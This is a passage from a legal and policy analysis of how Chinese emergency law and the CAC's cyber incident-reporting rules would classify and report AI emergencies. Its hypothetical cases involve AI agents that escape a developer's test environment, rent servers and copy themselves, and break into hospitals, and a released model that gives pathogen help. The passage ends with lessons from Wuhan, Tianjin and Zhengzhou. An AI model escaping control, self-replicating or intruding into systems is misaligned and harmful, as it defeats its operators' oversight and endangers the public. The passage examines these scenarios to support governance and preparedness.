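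Classifying the event as an "accident disaster" doesn't by itself settle which agency leads. The agents escaped from a company in Hangzhou in the course of its business, so the event could also count as a workplace accident at a business, the first item on the accident list. The Ministry of Emergency Management would then coordinate the response instead of the CAC. The cybersecurity reading is better, because the ministry's experience is with mines, factories and chemical plants, and it would have little to offer a developer trying to shut down software in Guizhou.

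Agents that lose their operators but don't break into any systems would be harder to classify. They might rent servers with a valid account, pay the bills and copy themselves. This doesn't clearly match any listed event, since no network has been damaged and no data stolen, yet it fits the definition of loss of control as well as the Hangzhou case does. Officials would have to rely on the "and so on" and explain why a customer who pays for its servers may cause serious social harm. I expect some would wait until the agents did something on the list.

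### A dangerous model as a public health event

The pathogen-help event fits the cybersecurity entries poorly because nobody has attacked a network. "Information security events" is a closer fit, since Chinese regulators often use "information security" to cover harmful content, and a model's instructions for making a pathogen are harmful content. But the harm officials fear is an outbreak, which suggests the public health category.

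If an AI event is classified as a public health emergency, more specific laws take precedence over the Emergency Response Law. The Constitution and Law Committee said in December 2023 that, in practice, conflicts between the general law and specialised ones arose mainly in public health, where one statute was under revision and another was being drafted. The revised Infectious Diseases Law took effect on 1 September 2025, according to NPC Observer's *April 2025* (2025), and the new Public Health Emergency Response Law followed on 1 November.

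Officials now work through three statutes in order. Article 2 of the Public Health Emergency Response Law gives priority to the Infectious Diseases Law where that law has special rules for major epidemics. The Public Health Emergency Response Law covers the rest, and the Emergency Response Law applies where neither has a rule. If someone used the model's help and people fell ill, this order would work as intended. The Infectious Diseases Law covers sudden infectious diseases of unknown cause as well as named diseases such as plague and cholera, so it could apply before doctors identified an engineered pathogen.

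The health statutes are less useful before anyone is ill. The Public Health Emergency Response Law covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious damage to the public's life and health. It lists major epidemics, clusters of unexplained illness and mass poisonings, followed by a catch-all for other events that seriously affect life and health. A model with public weights would have to fall under the catch-all. All the named examples involve people who are already sick, which is a reason to read the catch-all narrowly.

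There are also reasons to read it broadly. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) reports that medical institutions must report potential as well as actual public health emergencies within two hours. Teaching slides from Lanzhou University's school of public health, *突发公共卫生事件*, interpret an older health regulation with similar wording. Their list of "other events" includes biological terrorist attacks, lost or leaking radioactive material, abnormal changes in animals that carry disease, and any event that a higher health authority temporarily designates. Slides are a weak source for a point of law, and these concern a regulation rather than the new statute, but they show that people who train health workers thought an event could qualify without any patients.

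### Whether a capability "may cause" harm

The strongest objection to calling the pathogen-help event an emergency is that the rest of the Emergency Response Law distinguishes events from the possibility of events. Article 60 requires people to report an emergency event, or abnormal circumstances in which one may occur. Article 62 has local governments assess hidden dangers and the likelihood that an event will follow. Article 64 allows warnings when an event is about to happen or has become more likely. These articles would be largely redundant if every dangerous thing were already an emergency event because it "may cause" harm. On this view, "may cause" applies to something that has already happened but whose consequences are still uncertain, such as a crack in a dam. A worrying test result would only be a hidden danger.

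Lost radioactive material may be a useful comparison for a model found to be dangerous after its weights are made public. When a radioactive capsule falls off a lorry, nobody may be hurt for days, but the people responsible for it have lost control of the danger, and officials respond before anyone is injured. A developer similarly can't get public weights back. The comparison is imperfect because the developer published the weights on purpose, perhaps months earlier, and only the knowledge of what the model can do is new. Officials would have to treat that discovery as the sudden part of the event.

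The comparison is good enough to make an emergency classification defensible for this test event. It wouldn't work for a model still kept on the developer's own servers, which is much more like a dangerous chemical in a locked store. However, the law doesn't require officials to accept the comparison, and an official who preferred to wait could cite Articles 60 and 62 with some confidence.

Parts of the law would still apply to the model while officials waited. Article 2 extends the law to prevention, preparation, monitoring and warning, so officials could use those chapters for a danger that hadn't yet become an event. Article 72 has governments start a response after an event occurs, but section 3.2.2 of the National Plan also has them start one when they judge that an event is going to occur. A report that a particular group was trying to make the pathogen would probably meet that standard,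 but the test result alone probably wouldn't.

### Foreign agents and the social safety route

In the foreign-agents event, the intrusion at a single hospital could reasonably fall under three categories. It is a cybersecurity event, and so an accident disaster. If it interrupts treatment, it may seriously affect the public's life and health, which could make it a public health event. Because an American laboratory runs the agents, it also looks like a foreign-related event, which the plan lists under social safety.

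There are good reasons to classify the event as a social safety incident in the first hours. Breaking into a hospital's network is normally a crime, criminal cases are on the same list, and the police have investigators who trace intruders. The hospital's staff can't tell whether the intruder is an experiment or a criminal gang, so treating it as a criminal is a sensible precaution. The same is true of the escaped-agents event until someone traces the agents to Hangzhou.

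The case for the social safety category weakens once officials learn what happened. That category's list mostly covers deliberate acts by people such as criminals, terrorists and crowds, but the laboratory's staff may not have intended the intrusion or even known about it. Prosecutors could still look for negligence, but the urgent work would be technical. The term "foreign-related" also describes who is involved rather than what went wrong, so on its own it doesn't help doctors decide which machines to disconnect.

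The location of the harm matters too. Under Article 104, the foreign ministry leads the response to emergency events outside China that harm or may harm Chinese citizens or companies. The hospital is in China, so the article wouldn't normally apply, even though the agents' servers are abroad. The article would apply if the same agents broke into a Chinese company's office in Singapore.

The social safety category fits best when somebody deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to plan a terrorist attack with a pathogen. It also fits when the main damage is to public confidence. If escaped AI agents emptied bank accounts and depositors began to queue outside branches, the police and financial regulators would have to deal with the queues, whatever their cause.

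### Events that belong to more than one category

The plan's clause on overlaps of this kind also covers secondary or derivative events (次生、衍生事件), such as a fire after an earthquake.

This helps with the escaped-agents event because officials can classify it as a cybersecurity event and, if the agents later disable a hospital, treat the effect on patients as a secondary public health event without withdrawing the first classification. Under Article 95 of the Emergency Response Law, officials can face disciplinary action if they fail to take necessary precautions and a secondary event follows. A CAC official who secured the networks but didn't warn hospitals could therefore be disciplined.

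The clause doesn't specify which category governs when two apply from the start, or which ministry decides. It also has no procedure for changing a classification. Officials can change the level of a warning or response, but neither the law nor the plan explains how a case passes from the police to the CAC when an event first blamed on a criminal gang turns out to be a runaway experiment. This hardly matters in a flood, because the type of emergency is obvious. In the first two days of an AI event, the classification would be a guess, and if it were wrong, the wrong ministry would be responsible for correcting it.

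### What depends on the choice

The classification has its most immediate effect on who coordinates at national level.

| Category | National coordinator | Event grade | Colour-coded warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident disaster (cybersecurity, network data security or information security event) | CAC | Four grades | Possible |
| Accident disaster (workplace accident) | Ministry of Emergency Management | Four grades | Possible |
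| Public health event | National Health Commission | Four grades, with criteria from the health authorities | Possible |
| Social safety event | Ministry of Public Security | Separate rules | Not provided for |

The bodies in the second column would respond to the same event with different staff and habits. The CAC knows the developers and can reach the platforms that host their models. The health commission could prepare hospitals for an outbreak, but its doctors would not necessarily know what a model's weights are. The police can question people and seize computers, which is useful if someone is to blame.

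Social safety events also have different prevention rules. The duty to register sources of danger doesn't cover them. Instead, Article 34 has local officials settle disputes that might lead to trouble. Colour-coded warnings don't apply either, and when a social safety event is about to happen, Article 69 requires only a report to higher authorities. If officials put the pathogen-help event in this category because only a terrorist would use the model, they would lose the warning system in the one test event where there is still time to warn.

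The classification also changes the developer's duties. Under Article 78, an organisation that has suffered an accident disaster must control the source of danger and stop the harm from spreading. If its own problems have caused a social safety event, it must report the event and quickly send a senior person to the scene to calm people down. The drafters clearly had a labour dispute or an angry crowd in mind, and sending an executive to the scene would not remove an AI agent from a server. The government's emergency measures also differ between social safety events and the other three categories, although some, such as closing premises, are available in both.

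Accident disaster is the best default category for loss of control because it brings in the CAC, lets officials issue warnings, and requires the developer to contain the event. For a dangerous biological capability, public health is the better category if officials accept that the event has begun and the CAC handles the model itself.

### A new entry or a new category

China could remove much of this uncertainty by amending the texts. The smallest amendment would add "AI safety events" to the accident disasters in section 1.3 of the plan, next to network data security. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council could make this change without the legislature because the list is already open-ended. Officials would then know how to classify AI agents that rent servers and copy themselves without breaking into any system.

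Adding a fifth category would require amending Article 2 and the articles that treat the existing categories differently, including those on hazard registration, warnings and emergency measures. The last revision of the law took two and a half years from its first reading, and legislators left the categories unchanged. In June 2024 the Constitution and Law Committee gathered the bill's provisions on technology into Article 56, where AI is still only a tool for responders.

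The argument for a separate category is that AI events differ from other emergencies, since the same model can cause a network failure, an outbreak and a bank run. A separate category could have one lead body, one set of grades and emergency measures written for software. Officials wouldn't have to guess at intent before deciding who was in charge. The new category would also show ministries that the leadership expected them to prepare.

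The drawback of a separate AI category is that it would sort events by technology, while the present categories mostly sort them by what happens. As AI spreads into factories, hospitals and banks, more accidents of every kind will involve it. Officials would have to decide whether an explosion at a chemical plant run by an AI system was an AI event or an industrial accident, a distinction of little use to the firefighters responding to it. The new boundary would produce at least as many disputes as the old ones.

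Adding an entry to the accident list is the better option for now, because it is quick and covers the cases that fit the existing categories worst. The entry would need to be limited, for example to events in which the operators can't promptly stop or reverse what a system is doing, or every software fault would qualify. It would also leave unsettled the case of a model that helps someone with a pathogen, since it would bring in the CAC but not the health commission. When a model is dangerous in another agency's field, the plan would have to name both agencies and give one of them the final decision.

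## Reporting an AI event: who must report, to whom and how fast

Bystanders can report a flood or a factory fire, but the developer's engineers may be the only people able to notice that an AI agent has left its test environment. They may prefer to keep quiet until they understand what happened. Two sets of rules are meant to ensure that the government finds out anyway. The Emergency Response Law and the National Plan require people to report "immediately" but set no deadline in hours. The CAC's measures on cybersecurity incidents set deadlines of one to four hours.

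### The chain from the company to Beijing

Under Article 78 of the Emergency Response Law, an organisation that has had an accident disaster or a public health event must report to the county-level government while it tries to contain the harm. A company therefore can't wait for the results of its own investigation before it reports. In a large city such as Hangzhou, the county-level government is the government of the urban district.

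Article 60 requires everyone else to report emergency events and abnormal circumstances immediately to the local government, the responsible department or a designated professional body. Whoever receives the report must immediately check it or, if the matter belongs to another office, pass it on. With an AI event, many people would contact the wrong office. For example, a hospital technician might call the police about an intruder that the CAC is better able to identify.

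The county government normally reports one level up. Article 17 allows it to skip levels when necessary, and requires it to report directly online or through an automatic system if it has the means.

Departments report in parallel with governments. Under Article 61, a department that learns of an event must inform the other departments concerned at its own level and report to the department above it. In Hangzhou, for example, the district government would report to the city government, and the district's cyberspace office would report to the city's cyberspace office. If an official delays one report, the other can still reach the city.

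The category of the event makes little difference to how officials report it. The reports that Article 69 requires for social safety events follow the same route, with the same permission to skip levels, so officials have no reason to delay a report because they can't yet tell whether a crime or an out-of-control experiment caused the event.

### What the 2024 revision added

The revision kept the basic chain and tightened it at several points.

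| Subject | 2007 law | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| County government | Reports at once and may skip levels | Also reports online or automatically where it can |
| Departments | Inform other departments at their own level | Also report to the department above |
| Members of the public and companies | Report an emergency event they learn of | Also report abnormal circumstances in which one may occur |
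| Banned conduct | Late, false, concealed or omitted reports | Also telling others to delay, falsify or conceal a report, and obstructing other people's reports |
| Complaints | No general channel | A unified channel, with confidentiality for those who use it |
| Fines on organisations | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan | Also 200,000 to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases |

The bans on instructing and obstructing others respond to earlier disasters in which officials held back bad news. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) compares the two drafts with the final text and shows that the bans were in the first draft of December 2021. Legislators added the departments' duty to report upward two years later.

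The public's duty to report changed twice during drafting. The 2021 draft covered people who learned of an emergency event. The 2023 draft instead covered people who found abnormal circumstances that might lead to one, which, read literally, left out events that had already happened. The final law covers both. Including abnormal circumstances is important for AI because an engineer may see an agent behaving strangely hours before anyone suffers a loss.

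Article 9 of the law requires the state to publish a single channel for complaints about people who fail in their emergency duties. The authorities must investigate, tell the complainant the result and keep the complainant's details confidential. Both drafts in Wei's chart listed whom people could complain about, including "relevant organisations" and their staff. Under those drafts, complaints went to a higher level of government. The final version drops the list and lets people complain to any government or department concerned.

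An engineer whose employer was hiding an escaped agent could probably use this channel, although Chinese statutes mostly use the word for "duties" (职责) when referring to officials. Dropping the list looks like an attempt to cover more people, and companies do have emergency duties under Article 78. The engineer would get confidentiality and a general promise to protect complainants' lawful rights. But the complaint provision doesn't expressly prohibit dismissal, which a lone whistleblower on a small team might reasonably fear.

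### Penalties for silence

Under Article 95, officials face disciplinary action for late, false, concealed or omitted reports, for telling others to make them, and for obstructing other people's reports, if this has consequences. The discipline must take into account the event's causes and results, how officials handled it, and how far the person was at fault, which gives some protection to an official who passed on an incomplete report in good faith.

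The rules for companies are weaker. The bans in Article 61 apply to "relevant organisations and personnel", which would include a manager who tells an engineer to say nothing until Monday. But Article 95 punishes only people in government, and the fines in Article 96 are for other failures:

- not taking required precautions, where a "larger" or more serious event results;
- not removing a known hidden danger, with the same result;
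- neglecting emergency supplies or equipment, where this leads to such an event or makes the harm worse;
- not organising a rescue promptly after an event, with serious consequences.

Failure to report is not on the list, so a developer that hid an escape but worked hard to stop the agents might pay no fine under the article. It could still have to compensate victims under Article 100 if its silence made the damage worse, and prosecutors could act if it had committed a crime.

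Even where Article 96 applies, the maximum fine is 1 million yuan (roughly US$140,000), which is small for a large AI company. Authorities can also halt the company's business and suspend or revoke its licences, which would worry its managers far more. If another law sets a heavier penalty for the same conduct, that penalty applies.

### What the National Plan requires in a report

Section 3.3.1 of the National Plan repeats the bans on late and false reports and adds a ban on suppressing urgent information. It requires "the organisation involved" (涉事单位) to report truthfully to the local Party committee, government or department, to request any support it needs, and to send further reports as the situation changes. Anyone who learns of an event should report it by calling the police on 110 or through another channel.

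A report should give the time and place, the source of the information, the nature of the event, its reach and the damage, people killed, injured, ill or missing, the likely development and the measures already taken. The drafters had physical disasters in mind. In the escaped-agents event, the developer could describe its countermeasures but would struggle to give a place, because the event has no single location. The list also leaves out facts that a technical team would want in the first hour, such as which model the agents use, what credentials they hold and whether they can copy themselves. A developer could add these facts, but a duty officer working from the list might not ask for them.

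The plan's most useful rule for AI is that officials must immediately report any event that could develop into a major or especially major one, whatever the grading standards say. Normally, they use an event's grade to decide what to report upward. Under this rule, a local office with one compromised company and no loss figures must still report if it thinks the intruder could spread. If the intruder is an AI agent, the official on duty would need to recognise that it can spread.

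### The CAC's deadlines

The CAC published its incident reporting measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the measures create no new substantive duties and that the underlying duties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The measures do give companies precise deadlines, which the CAC's published answers to reporters (2025) set out for three groups. The shortest deadline applies to critical information infrastructure, which means the networks and systems whose failure could seriously harm national security, the economy or public welfare.

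| Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Next step for a major or especially major incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, where critical information infrastructure is affected | The body that oversees protection in that sector, and the police | 1 hour | That body tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within half an hour |
| Central Party and state bodies and their affiliates | Their own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | The office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
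| All other network operators | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |

An ordinary company's report of a major incident should thus reach Beijing within five hours. Mondaq's *China Releases Final Measures on Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* says the draft measures had given such companies only one hour. Some industries have additional rules. Linklaters' *China world's strictest 1-hour cybersecurity incident reporting regime* describes central bank rules, in force since August 2025, that require financial institutions to send a brief report of a significant incident within an hour. If the escaped agents entered a bank's systems, the central bank might learn of them before the provincial CAC office did.

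Lawyers disagree about whether the reporting deadlines apply to minor incidents. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* applies them to every grade of incident, including "general" ones. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) applies them from the "larger" grade up, which an incident reaches if, for example, it affects the personal information of more than a million people. The text of the measures supports Morgan Lewis' reading. In China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an operator first grades the incident and then reports it if it belongs to one of the top three grades. But the CAC's own answers mention no minimum grade, so a cautious company would report a doubtful case.

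Under the measures, an operator that can't yet assess an incident's causes, impact or likely development may first report only the basic facts, including what it has done so far, and supply the rest within 24 hours. It must report significant new findings immediately and send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. The measures' full list of what a report must contain suits an AI emergency better than the National Plan's list, because it includes the vulnerabilities used, the possible attacker and leads for an investigation.

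Companies have stronger reasons to report under these measures than under the Emergency Response Law. If late, false or concealed reporting causes serious harm, the operator and the people responsible face heavier penalties. The authorities may reduce or waive the penalty for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. A developer unsure whether its agents had caused damage would therefore have some reason to report early.

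### Which AI events the measures reach

The CAC defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a defect or something outside anyone's control. A break-in at a company by an AI agent fits this definition.

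The companies that the escaped agents enter clearly have a duty to report if the incident is serious enough. The developer's duty is less clear, because its agents have damaged other people's systems while its own may be working normally apart from a flaw in the test environment. A regulator could say that the developer must report the incident because this flaw caused it. The developer's lawyers could answer that an operator only has to report incidents on its own network. China Law Library's translation partly supports the lawyers, since it defines an incident as harm to systems or data "maintained by network service providers", but that phrase could also cover the victims' systems.

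In the foreign-agents event, the hospital must report within four hours, or within one hour if the affected system is critical information infrastructure. If staff suspect a crime, they must also report it to the police. The measures apply to foreign companies that run networks or provide services through networks in China, so an American laboratory that does neither has no duty to report, even if it knows what its agents are doing in the hospital.

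The measures don't cover the event in which a model helps someone with a pathogen, because the model has damaged no network. They also don't cover agents that rent servers and copy themselves without breaking into anything. In both cases, the developer and officials would have to rely on the general duties in the Emergency Response Law.

Anyone can report to the CAC through its reporting channels, including the 12387 hotline, a website and a WeChat mini-program. The measures only encourage outsiders to report, but Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law requires them to if the incident is an emergency event. A security researcher who finds the agents would do well to call 12387 in either case, because the people there are more likely than a district duty officer to understand the message.

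### The escaped-agents event, hour by hour

The timeline below assumes that the victims notice the agents fairly quickly. The hours are invented, and OpenAI's week-long delay after the Hugging Face attack suggests that they are optimistic.

| Hour | What happens | Who must report | Where the duty is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents leave the developer's test environment | Nobody | Nobody knows, and every duty begins with knowledge |
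| 3 | A data centre in Guizhou sees unusual traffic from the developer's machines | The data centre, if this counts as abnormal circumstances | Its own network is unharmed and the customer has paid |
| 6 | A company in one province finds an intruder | The company: to the county at once, and to the provincial CAC office by hour 10 | No clear duty if it takes the intrusion for a minor one |
| 10 | The provincial CAC office has the company's report | The office: to the national CAC by hour 11 if the incident is major | No hourly deadline if it looks only "larger" |
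| 14 | Companies in four more provinces find intruders | Each company, separately | Nobody has an express duty to compare the reports |
| 20 | An engineer finds agents running outside the test environment | The developer and the engineer, on a broad reading of Article 60 | The developer knows of no damage |
| 30 | The developer matches its logs to the intrusions | The developer | None |
| 48 | The first loss figures arrive | The developer and the victims, in further reports | None |

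The data centre at hour 3 could give the earliest warning, but it has little reason to, because heavy traffic is normal for AI companies and reporting a customer to the government is bad for business. The CAC's measures require operators' contracts with security and maintenance suppliers to oblige the suppliers to notify the operator of incidents. If the data centre has such a contract, it would warn the developer, whose engineers would then have a reason to look. Neither the measures nor the contract would require the data centre to tell the authorities.

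At hour 14, officials have enough reports to see that something unusual is happening, but the reports are split among five provincial offices. Under Article 62, a local government that thinks a major event is possible must warn related areas, but each government assesses signs of danger mainly for its own territory. Under the National Plan, an official who recognises the pattern must report it immediately, whatever the grade of the individual incident they are handling. The national computer emergency response team may be best placed to notice the pattern, since the 12387 website and mailbox use its internet domain. But the team can only compare the reports it receives, and a company may report to its provincial office in another way.

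The gap at hour 20 is the most serious because the developer can do more than anyone else to stop the agents. Article 78 applies to an organisation that has had an accident disaster, and the developer could claim that it has had only a failed test. The National Plan's phrase, "the organisation involved", fits the developer better, though a plan is a weaker basis for a court ruling than a statute. Article 60 is the best basis for a duty to report, because agents running where nobody put them are abnormal circumstances by any ordinary reading, and an emergency may well follow.

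If the developer accepts that argument, officials hear of its role at hour 20 instead of hour 30. Those ten hours matter because software can copy itself in minutes. The developer's report would also go first to the district in Hangzhou and the CAC office in Zhejiang, neither of which controls the machines in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Officials in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia would have to wait for Zhejiang or the national CAC to tell them, unless the developer called them itself.

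### Reporting a dangerous test result

In the pathogen-help event, only a test has taken place. Article 35 appears to cover this situation. It requires every organisation to check regularly for hazards and to report emergency events that may occur in the organisation, along with the precautions it has taken, to the local government or department concerned.

Two phrases in Article 35 make it hard to apply to AI developers. The first, "in the organisation" (本单位), suits a chemical plant whose own tanks might leak, but an outbreak caused by someone who downloaded a model would not occur in the developer's organisation. The organisation must also report "in accordance with regulations" (按照规定), so its duty depends partly on other rules. The CAC's incident measures don't supply those rules because they cover harm to networks. A developer could therefore argue that Article 35 gives it no deadline,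 no reporting form and no threshold for what counts as a dangerous result.

Article 60 has neither restriction. Its duty to report applies immediately and to anyone, including an outside laboratory that ran the test for the developer. The dispute would be over whether the result counts as "abnormal circumstances". A test score measures what a model can do when asked, and models regularly improve. If every higher score were abnormal, developers would report constantly and officials would stop reading the reports. A result showing that a public model gives substantial help with a pathogen is much harder to dismiss as normal, because unknown people can already use the model to get that help. The legislature added "abnormal circumstances" so that officials would hear of dangers before they became events, and including this result serves that purpose.

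The better view is that the developer must report the result if the model's weights are public. If the model is still on the company's own servers, where the company can restrict access or switch it off, it is doubtful whether Article 60 requires a report, and Article 35 would require one only with a supporting rule. This creates a poor incentive, because the best time for officials to learn of a dangerous capability is before the company publishes the weights.

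The penalties do little to correct this. A developer that doesn't report the result risks no fine for that alone. If an outbreak of at least the "larger" grade follows, Article 96 allows a fine for failing to remove a hidden danger that the company had found. This ground would not apply to a company that never tested for biological risks, because it would not have found the danger. Authorities could still accuse it of neglecting required precautions, but they would have to point to a rule that required the test.

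## Why reports failed in Wuhan, Tianjin and Zhengzhou

China already had reporting duties, and penalties for neglecting them, when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, a warehouse exploded in Tianjin, and floods killed hundreds of people in and around Zhengzhou. The rules failed differently each time. Local officials in Wuhan withheld cases from a reporting system meant to bypass them. Firefighters in Tianjin went to a fire without knowing what was burning. Zhengzhou carried on much as usual despite repeated red warnings. The State Council sent investigation teams to Tianjin and Zhengzhou, while the evidence on Wuhan comes mainly from scholars, journalists and health officials who contradict one another.

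### Wuhan and the direct-reporting system

After SARS, China built an online system through which hospital doctors could report infectious diseases directly to the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) explains that reports would no longer have to pass through each layer of government and would take hours instead of days. In the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China CDC, said the system cost 730 million yuan and had worked well for bird flu and plague, though those outbreaks were much smaller.

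Officials had also practised for an outbreak. In July 2019 the National Health Commission ran a national exercise in which participants rehearsed how to report an acute infectious disease arriving from abroad. Hubei, the province around Wuhan, held similar exercises before an international military sports event. In spring 2019 George Gao, the head of China CDC, had said he was very confident that nothing like SARS would happen again.

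On 29 December 2019 a Wuhan doctor, Zhang Jixian, got her hospital to report several patients with an unusual pneumonia to the city and provincial authorities. The province later gave her an award, which Good Authority, a political science website, calls a reminder that nobody had reported the earlier cases. The next day the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices, which leaked online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. Gao learned of the outbreak from social media that day.

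Health officials disagree about what went wrong. Hubei maintains that the city and provincial CDCs passed the information to Beijing promptly at the end of December. Feng Zijian, a deputy head of China CDC, said the direct-reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously". Another CDC leader blamed the hierarchy in the reporting chain. Echowall notes that this is a strange explanation, since the system was meant to avoid such a hierarchy.

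Yang better explains the failure by pointing out that the people who used the software did not work for the central government, even though it sent reports directly to Beijing. In practice, local CDCs answered to the health commission and government of their own city or province, and those governments cared about stability and controlling the news. According to an account on Energy Bulletin, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who withheld cases because they disliked passing on bad news. Doctors who shared warnings with colleagues got into trouble.

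Some medical specialists instead blamed rigorous testing rules, which they called the most probable reason for slow confirmation, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s post-Sars reporting system may explain long delays in announcing new cases*. The official numbers partly fit this explanation. Wuhan announced 27 cases, 7 of them critical, on 31 December, according to *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), a post on ProMED, a US-based platform that shares early news of outbreaks. By 3 January China had told the World Health Organization of 44 patients, according to a ProMED post two days later. When Wuhan announced the first death on 11 January, the count was 41, which included only confirmed cases. Testing rules could explain why the count barely moved in early January, before it surged, but not the delay in December, when hospitals had a cluster of patients with an unexplained illness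 and could have reported it without knowing the cause. Yang Gonghuan, who had helped set up the system, told reporters that the rules plainly required a report, according to NZ Herald.

Faster reporting would not have been enough by itself. By the turn of the year, laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing had sequenced the virus's genome, and on New Year's Eve city officials decided to close the seafood market where many patients had worked or shopped. Yang argues that officials and experts read this evidence too narrowly, concentrating on animals at the market and underestimating the chance that people were infecting each other. The correction came partly from outside Wuhan. Experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen recognised the risk of human transmission relatively early, and in mid-January Thailand and Japan found infected travellers. NZ Herald cites a study, co-written by someone who worked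 for Wuhan's CDC, which estimated that aggressive action a week earlier in January could have cut infections by two-thirds.

### Tianjin and the missing list of chemicals

At 22:51 on 12 August 2015, a fire started among containers at a dangerous-goods warehouse in the port of Tianjin that belonged to a private company, Ruihai International Logistics. Nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material that can ignite by itself once it dries out, had overheated in the summer weather. The first fire crew arrived at 22:56, and its commander asked the company's workers what was burning, but none of them knew. The city's fire command centre telephoned the port's fire brigade three times for information while more crews set out. At 23:34 the warehouse exploded, and 31 seconds later it exploded again with the force of about 430 tonnes of TNT.

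The State Council's *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016) recorded 165 dead, 8 missing and 798 injured. Ninety-nine of the dead were firefighters. By December 2015 investigators had confirmed direct losses of 6.866 billion yuan, or roughly US$1 billion.

The investigators found that neither the company's managers nor the workers who loaded the containers knew the types, quantities or properties of the chemicals in the area where the fire began. Within days of the explosion, the city's work safety regulator said it could not list the chemicals either, because the stock changed constantly as goods passed through, the blast had wrecked the company's office, and its managers gave conflicting accounts (Zhengzhou Evening News, 2015).

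The investigators eventually produced the list, which had 111 kinds of goods weighing 11,383.79 tonnes, including 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which can explode in a fire, and 680.5 tonnes of sodium cyanide, a poison. They compiled it from the port's dangerous-goods system, declarations to the maritime authority, customs records, witness statements and information from the manufacturers. Much of the answer to the fire commander's question was therefore already in three government computer systems during the fire, but nobody had combined the data. The investigators complained that the country had no shared platform where departments could see each other's data on chemicals.

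Officials had also missed chances to discover the dangers themselves. The port's fire brigade visited Ruihai several times but never entered the part of the yard under customs supervision, where the fire started. A branch of the district's work safety bureau knew that the company stored dangerous chemicals but supervised it as an ordinary business. Ruihai had not registered its major hazards, although the rules required it to, and operated for 11 months without a licence or any other approval. One of the people who controlled the company used cash, shopping cards and golf outings to obtain irregular approvals from transport officials. A private safety assessor, which should have been an independent check, left serious faults out of its reports and concluded that the site basically met the rules. Rules also banned the storage of ammonium nitrate in the port, so an accurate list of the chemicals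 on site would have been evidence against the company.

Lu, Fu and Xue (2017), in *天津港“8·12”危险品仓库火灾爆炸事故行为原因研究*, used a model of how accidents develop to conclude that the company's own organisation was the main cause and that outside factors had only a weak influence. That is a reasonable account of why the fire started, but it explains less about why so many firefighters were standing next to 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which depended much more on what the authorities had failed to find out.

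### Zhengzhou and the five red warnings

Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, had plenty of information in July 2021. On 20 July its main weather station recorded 624.1 millimetres of rain, nearly as much as the city normally gets in a year. The floods left 398 people dead or missing across the province, 380 of them in Zhengzhou and the smaller cities it administers. Most of the times below come from *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022), Zhengzhou Daily's interview with the State Council's investigators. The first comes from the newspaper's report the morning after the storm.

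| Time on 20 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | The city raises its flood response from level four to level two |
| 13:00 to 15:00 | More than 90% of the deaths and disappearances in the four hill cities west of Zhengzhou take place |
| 16:01 | The weather service issues its fifth red warning |
| 16:30 | The city starts a level-one response |
| By 17:00 | 201.9 millimetres of rain fall in one hour, a record for mainland China |

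The hill cities accounted for 251 of the dead and missing, so for most victims the top response level came at least an hour and a half too late. The investigators also found that the city should have declared a level-one response earlier, when the Changzhuang reservoir came close to failing, because the rules required it. They said Zhengzhou had no effective way to turn forecasts into action. Officials confused forecasts with warnings, several departments issued warnings separately, and the advice attached to those warnings was not specific or compulsory enough.

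A red warning should have led Zhengzhou to stop public gatherings, classes and business, but the city stopped none of them. People went to work, the underground kept running, and most of those who died were scattered across the area, going about their normal day. Fourteen people died on underground Line 5 and six in a flooded road tunnel. Investigators attributed both incidents partly to operators who failed to stop traffic or close the tunnel in time.

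Before the storm, Zhengzhou's leaders assumed that rain in northern China would not be very heavy and that the main risks were the Yellow River and the reservoirs. The investigators said the city therefore lost two days, 17 and 18 July, when it could have prepared. On the 20th the leaders hurried from one trouble spot to another. Some ran into each other, some got stuck on the road, and no senior official was in the command centre to follow what was happening across the city.

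Reporting failed after the flood as well. Officials didn't compile casualty figures every day as required, and at various stages they concealed 139 deaths and disappearances, more than a third of Zhengzhou's eventual total. The city hid 75, the counties 49, and townships and urban subdistricts 15. Concealment was therefore not only a matter of junior officials misleading their bosses, since the city would normally have collected the figures from the levels below it. Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds* describes local officials as misleading their superiors. In one town, officials misreported how five workers had died in an explosion at a flooded aluminium plant, and used reconstruction funds to compensate the families.

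### How far the comparison with AI holds

Wuhan's experience is a reason to doubt that parallel reporting by governments and departments would help much in the escaped-agents event. A district's cyberspace office works alongside the leaders who run the district, much as Wuhan's CDC worked alongside local leaders. If the district's leaders wanted to protect a valued company in Hangzhou, the district government and the cyberspace office might both fail to report. The CAC's incident measures are more useful here because an ordinary company reports to the provincial office without relying on the district.

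Hangzhou would also find it harder than Wuhan did to keep the matter local. Almost all the early COVID-19 patients were in one city, whereas the escaped agents leave victims in several provinces within a day. A company in another province has its own logs and authorities, so Zhejiang can't stop it from reporting. The mistake about the market is more likely to recur. If the first victims report an ordinary hacker, that report could reach Beijing on time and still lead investigators to look for a person instead of the agents.

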